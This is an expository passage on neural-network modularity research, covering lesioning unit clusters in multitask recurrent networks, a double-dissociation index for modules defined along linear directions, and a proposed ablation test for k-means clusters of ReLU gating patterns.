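Reversing the sign of a ReLU unit's output also differs from switching its gate. If the unit is off, its output stays at zero. If it is on with an output of 3, its output becomes −3, which no ReLU unit can produce. Switching the gate would mean setting an on unit's output to zero, or letting an off unit pass on its negative sum.

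By a rough calculation, reversing the signs of units' outputs creates four times as much noise in the next layer as shutting the same units' gates. If each unit is altered with probability $\alpha$ and contributes $c$ to a sum in the next layer, reversing its output adds a variance of $4\alpha(1-\alpha)c^2$ to that sum, while silencing it adds $\alpha(1-\alpha)c^2$. The collapse at 20% shows that the networks are sensitive to reversed outputs, but it probably overstates how sensitive ReLU networks are to errors in their gates.

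In a third experiment, Göring and colleagues changed training instead of the finished network, adding a penalty that pushed images of the same class to activate different units. With the penalty, a plain SiLU network with eight hidden layers still reached 97% accuracy on the training images but only about 40% on new images, compared with roughly 80% for similar networks without the penalty. This is some evidence that shared activation patterns help a network generalise, although the penalty may have disrupted other properties too.

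These experiments all used small image classifiers. Göring and colleagues leave language models and regression for future work, and the contextual task is a regression task because the network learns by reducing squared error on its output labels. The experiments also don't test groups of units. Even if the signs determine a network's answer, its units might not fall into a few groups, or the groups might not do separate work.

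### Lesioning clusters of units

In 2019, neuroscientists studied whether different units in a recurrent network do separate work. They trained the 256-unit network on 20 short tasks, such as pointing away from a stimulus or reporting the stronger of two stimuli. An extra input specified the task.

They measured how much each unit's response varied across the conditions of each task. This task variance is high if the unit distinguishes between the task's stimuli and zero if it gives the same response to all of them. They divided each unit's 20 task variances by the largest and grouped the units with k-means, which gave about 15 clusters.

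Task variance and gates would often group units the same way. A unit that is off throughout a task has a task variance of zero, so in the contextual task a unit that is off in context 1 would have variance only in contexts 2 and 3. The measures differ for units that are always on. These all have the same gating pattern, but task variance separates units whose output varies with the stimulus from units whose output is constant.

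The experimenters then lesioned each cluster by silencing its units and measured performance on all 20 tasks. Lesioning one cluster mainly affected the tasks that required the opposite response. Two other clusters each mattered for decisions about one type of stimulus. Another was used both for immediate comparisons and for comparisons with a remembered stimulus. So a cluster could perform a computation that several tasks shared, and the number of clusters didn't need to match the number of tasks.

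Later lesion experiments also found selective damage. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* identifies recurring patterns of activity that perform functions such as holding a direction in memory. When units can only have positive outputs, clusters of units implement these patterns, and lesioning a cluster harms the tasks that depend on its pattern. Sikarwar and Zhang lesioned clusters in their working-memory networks, and performance dropped in ways that matched the roles they had assigned to those clusters.

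*Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks* silences one cluster at a time in a network of 256 units that communicate in brief pulses, then adds the reverse test of leaving only one cluster active. In a recurrent network, these tests can give different results because a cluster may be necessary for a task but unable to perform it without the others. In a network with one hidden layer and a linear output, the contributions of the clusters add up, so the output of one cluster alone can be calculated from how much the output changes when that cluster is removed.

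The 2019 experimenters also tested 256 variations of their network's design. Over 80% of the networks with ReLU or softplus units had more than five clusters. Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU, $\ln(1+e^z)$, whose output is always positive. About 80% of the networks with tanh or a rectified version of tanh had only two clusters, the fewest that the procedure allowed. The rectified version has an off state, like ReLU, so an off state isn't enough to produce clusters. The experimenters did not determine why the units differed.

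### Modules of units and modules of directions

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) ask whether the networks without clusters really lack modules. They look for two parts of a hidden layer such that removing the first harms task 1 but not task 2, and removing the second does the reverse. Neuroscientists call this a double dissociation. It is stronger evidence of modules than a single lesion that harms only one task, since that task may simply be harder.

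Saha and colleagues multiply the layer's activity $h$ by a matrix $Q$ and divide the result into three parts:

$$Qh = (z_1,\; z_2,\; z_{\text{rest}}).$$

The first part is meant to serve task 1 and the second task 2, while the third holds everything else. To remove a part, they set it to zero at every time step and convert the result back to unit activity with $Q^{-1}$. What they allow $Q$ to do defines three levels of modularity:

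- At the unit level, $Q$ only reorders the units, so each part is a set of whole units.
- At the orthogonal level, $Q$ can rotate the activity, so a part can be a set of perpendicular directions that each involve many units.
- At the linear level, $Q$ can be any invertible matrix that doesn't stretch some directions too much more than others, so the directions no longer have to be perpendicular.

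Each level includes the previous one. To score a division, Saha and colleagues use the double-dissociation index

$$\text{DDI} = \max\big(0,\; \min(D_1, D_2) - \max(E_1, E_2)\big).$$

Here $D_i$ is the drop in accuracy on task $i$ after removing that task's own part, and $E_i$ is the drop after removing the other task's part. The index is the smaller $D_i$ minus the larger $E_i$, so a strong effect from one removal can't make up for a weak effect from the other.

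For example, in their networks for judging either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, removing the motion part lowered accuracy from 87% to 51% on motion and from 87% to 84% on colour. Removing the colour part lowered accuracy to 56% on colour and 85% on motion. Subtracting the larger unintended drop (about 0.04) from the smaller intended drop (about 0.31) gives an index of about 0.27 to 0.28, depending on rounding.

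The main comparison uses recurrent networks with 256 units and 11 of the tasks from 2019. It concerns two tasks that share no computation: pointing away from a stimulus and choosing the stronger of two stimuli.

| Level of division | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Whole units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| After a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| After a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The unit-level scores come from ranking units by how much more they vary in one task than in the other. For the tanh network, Saha and colleagues also searched for a better assignment of units, but this raised the index only to 0.08. Both networks performed every task with over 95% accuracy. The tanh network therefore kept the two tasks fairly separate, even though almost no set of whole units belonged to just one task.

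This result also shows that the two kinds of intervention test different things. Among the image classifiers, tanh networks depended least on response sizes, so signs worked better for them than for ReLU networks. In the recurrent networks, tanh was the activation function for which clusters of units failed to pick out modules. The networks and tasks differ, but these results suggest that on/off patterns could carry nearly all of a network's information even when clusters of units fail to pick out its modules.

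A flexible matrix might create a dissociation that the network doesn't have, so Saha and colleagues ran several controls on the motion-and-colour networks. Only the general linear maps separated the two tasks, with an average index of 0.26. Random maps that stretched the activity by the same amounts scored 0.0009, and maps learned from shuffled targets scored 0.01. Among the recurrent tasks, pairs that shared a computation never scored above about 0.05, even with the most favourable settings. Flexibility alone therefore did not produce a high score.

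The low scores for related tasks also show a limitation of the index. If two tasks rely on the same module, removing it harms both and the index is zero. A low score can therefore mean either that the network has no modules or that the chosen tasks share one.

Saha and colleagues found a similar pattern in pretrained models. In Swin-Base, an image model, dividing the units barely separated a picture's content from its artistic style, while a general linear map separated them well. But they only measured which pictures had similar activity within each part and didn't remove anything, so this is weaker evidence about what the model uses.

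### Why clustering misses mixed modules

Two units are enough to show the problem. Let $a$ be a signal that the network needs for task 1 and $b$ a signal that it needs for task 2. The units respond with

$$u_1 = a + b, \qquad u_2 = a - b .$$

The output weights recover the signals as $a = (u_1+u_2)/2$ and $b = (u_1-u_2)/2$. If $b$ is zero during task 1 and $a$ is zero during task 2, removing either unit halves the signal in both tasks. Because both tasks are affected equally, no division of whole units gives a dissociation. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, one axis carries $a$ and the other carries $b$, so we can remove either signal without affecting the other.

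Now suppose the responses are $u_1 = a + b$ and $u_2 = b$. The directions that carry $a$ and $b$ are no longer perpendicular, so a rotation can't separate them completely. A general linear map can separate them by computing $a = u_1 - u_2$ and $b = u_2$.

K-means can't find either of these modules, because it assigns each unit to one cluster and never combines parts of different units. Better measurements or a different $k$ wouldn't help. Any method that sorts whole units into groups has the same limitation, whether it compares gates, weights or task variance.

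ReLU networks suit clustering better because each gate belongs to one unit. A network can silence a signal in some context by switching off the units that carry it. But units that are always on behave linearly, so different computations within a common pathway need not use different units. The same is true of a contextual pathway on the inputs for which it is on. Algorithm 1 can therefore find a real pathway but miss several modules inside it.

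Saha and colleagues' method avoids this limitation, but its user has to name two functions in advance and provide examples of each, whereas Algorithm 1 needs only a dataset. The two methods could work together, with k-means first finding the pathways and a learned rotation then testing whether a pathway contains separable functions.

### A test for a cluster found by the algorithm

A cluster of gating patterns is a hypothesis about which units work together. Training a GDLN with the gates found by clustering tests whether those gates could explain how the network learns, but ablating the units tests them directly. Jarvis and colleagues did not report any ablations. Their contextual task would be a good place to start, because we can predict the effect of each ablation from the four pathways.

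The test could go as follows:

1. Fix $k$ and the centroids using some of the training runs, and keep other runs for the test.
2. In the final snapshot of a new run, assign each unit to its nearest centroid, leaving out units that are off for every input.
3. Write down how removing each cluster should change each output, based on the GDLN.
4. Set the outputs of one cluster's units to zero without retraining the network, and record the changes.
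5. Repeat this with many random sets of the same number of units from the same layer.

In the earlier example, a label should be 1 in context 1 and 0 in the other two. If each of the four clusters contains a quarter of the layer's units, the predictions for an item with this label are as follows.

| Units removed | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cluster off in context 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
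| Cluster off in context 2 | 5/6 | 0 | −1/6 |
| Random quarter of the layer, on average | 3/4 | 0 | 0 |

On average, a random set removes a quarter of every cluster, so all the outputs shrink in proportion. Removing a real cluster should instead produce specific wrong answers. The random sets show how much of the damage comes from losing that many units. If, say, none of 1,000 random sets matches the predicted errors as well as the cluster does, the cluster's match is unlikely to be due to chance.

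Some of these predictions are bound to succeed. Units that are off in context 1 output zero there, so removing them can't change the answers in that context. The gates alone would therefore produce what looks like selective sparing, even if the units had no common function. The evidence comes from the contexts in which the units are on, especially from the predicted errors of 1/3.

The double-dissociation index could mislead here for the same reason. Removing the cluster that is off in context 1 harms performance in context 2 but not in context 1, and removing the cluster that is off in context 2 does the reverse. The index would be positive, which might suggest a separate module for each context, even though both clusters are also used in context 3. Researchers should therefore report the effects of each removal on all contexts.

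The ReLU network's contextual units, unlike the GDLN's, receive the context as an input, so removing a cluster may shift all eight items in a context together in a way that the GDLN doesn't predict. The user could correct for this by subtracting each context's average change before comparing the two networks.

Removing a cluster may do more damage than removing a random set of equal size just because the cluster contains the units with the largest outgoing weights. A second control should match the random sets to the cluster by the total size of their contributions to the output. Removing clusters in pairs would also help, because two clusters that can replace each other may each seem unimportant when removed alone.

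Setting outputs to zero is a natural way to remove a contextual cluster, since its units are already off for some inputs. Units in the common pathway are never off, so silencing them puts the network in a state it never reached in training. For these units, replacing each output with its average is also worth trying, because it removes the information about the input but keeps the usual level of activity. Averaging would suit a contextual cluster poorly, because it would switch units on in a context where they should be off.

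Exact predictions like those in the table may not be available for a network trained on photographs or text, but the centroid still predicts which inputs a cluster can affect directly. A user could identify the ability that the cluster seems to serve using one set of inputs, then measure the damage to that ability on another set, with the same random controls. The ablations in OpenCoder showed that units that matter at one checkpoint may matter much less later, so the test should use cluster members from the same checkpoint as the network it alters.
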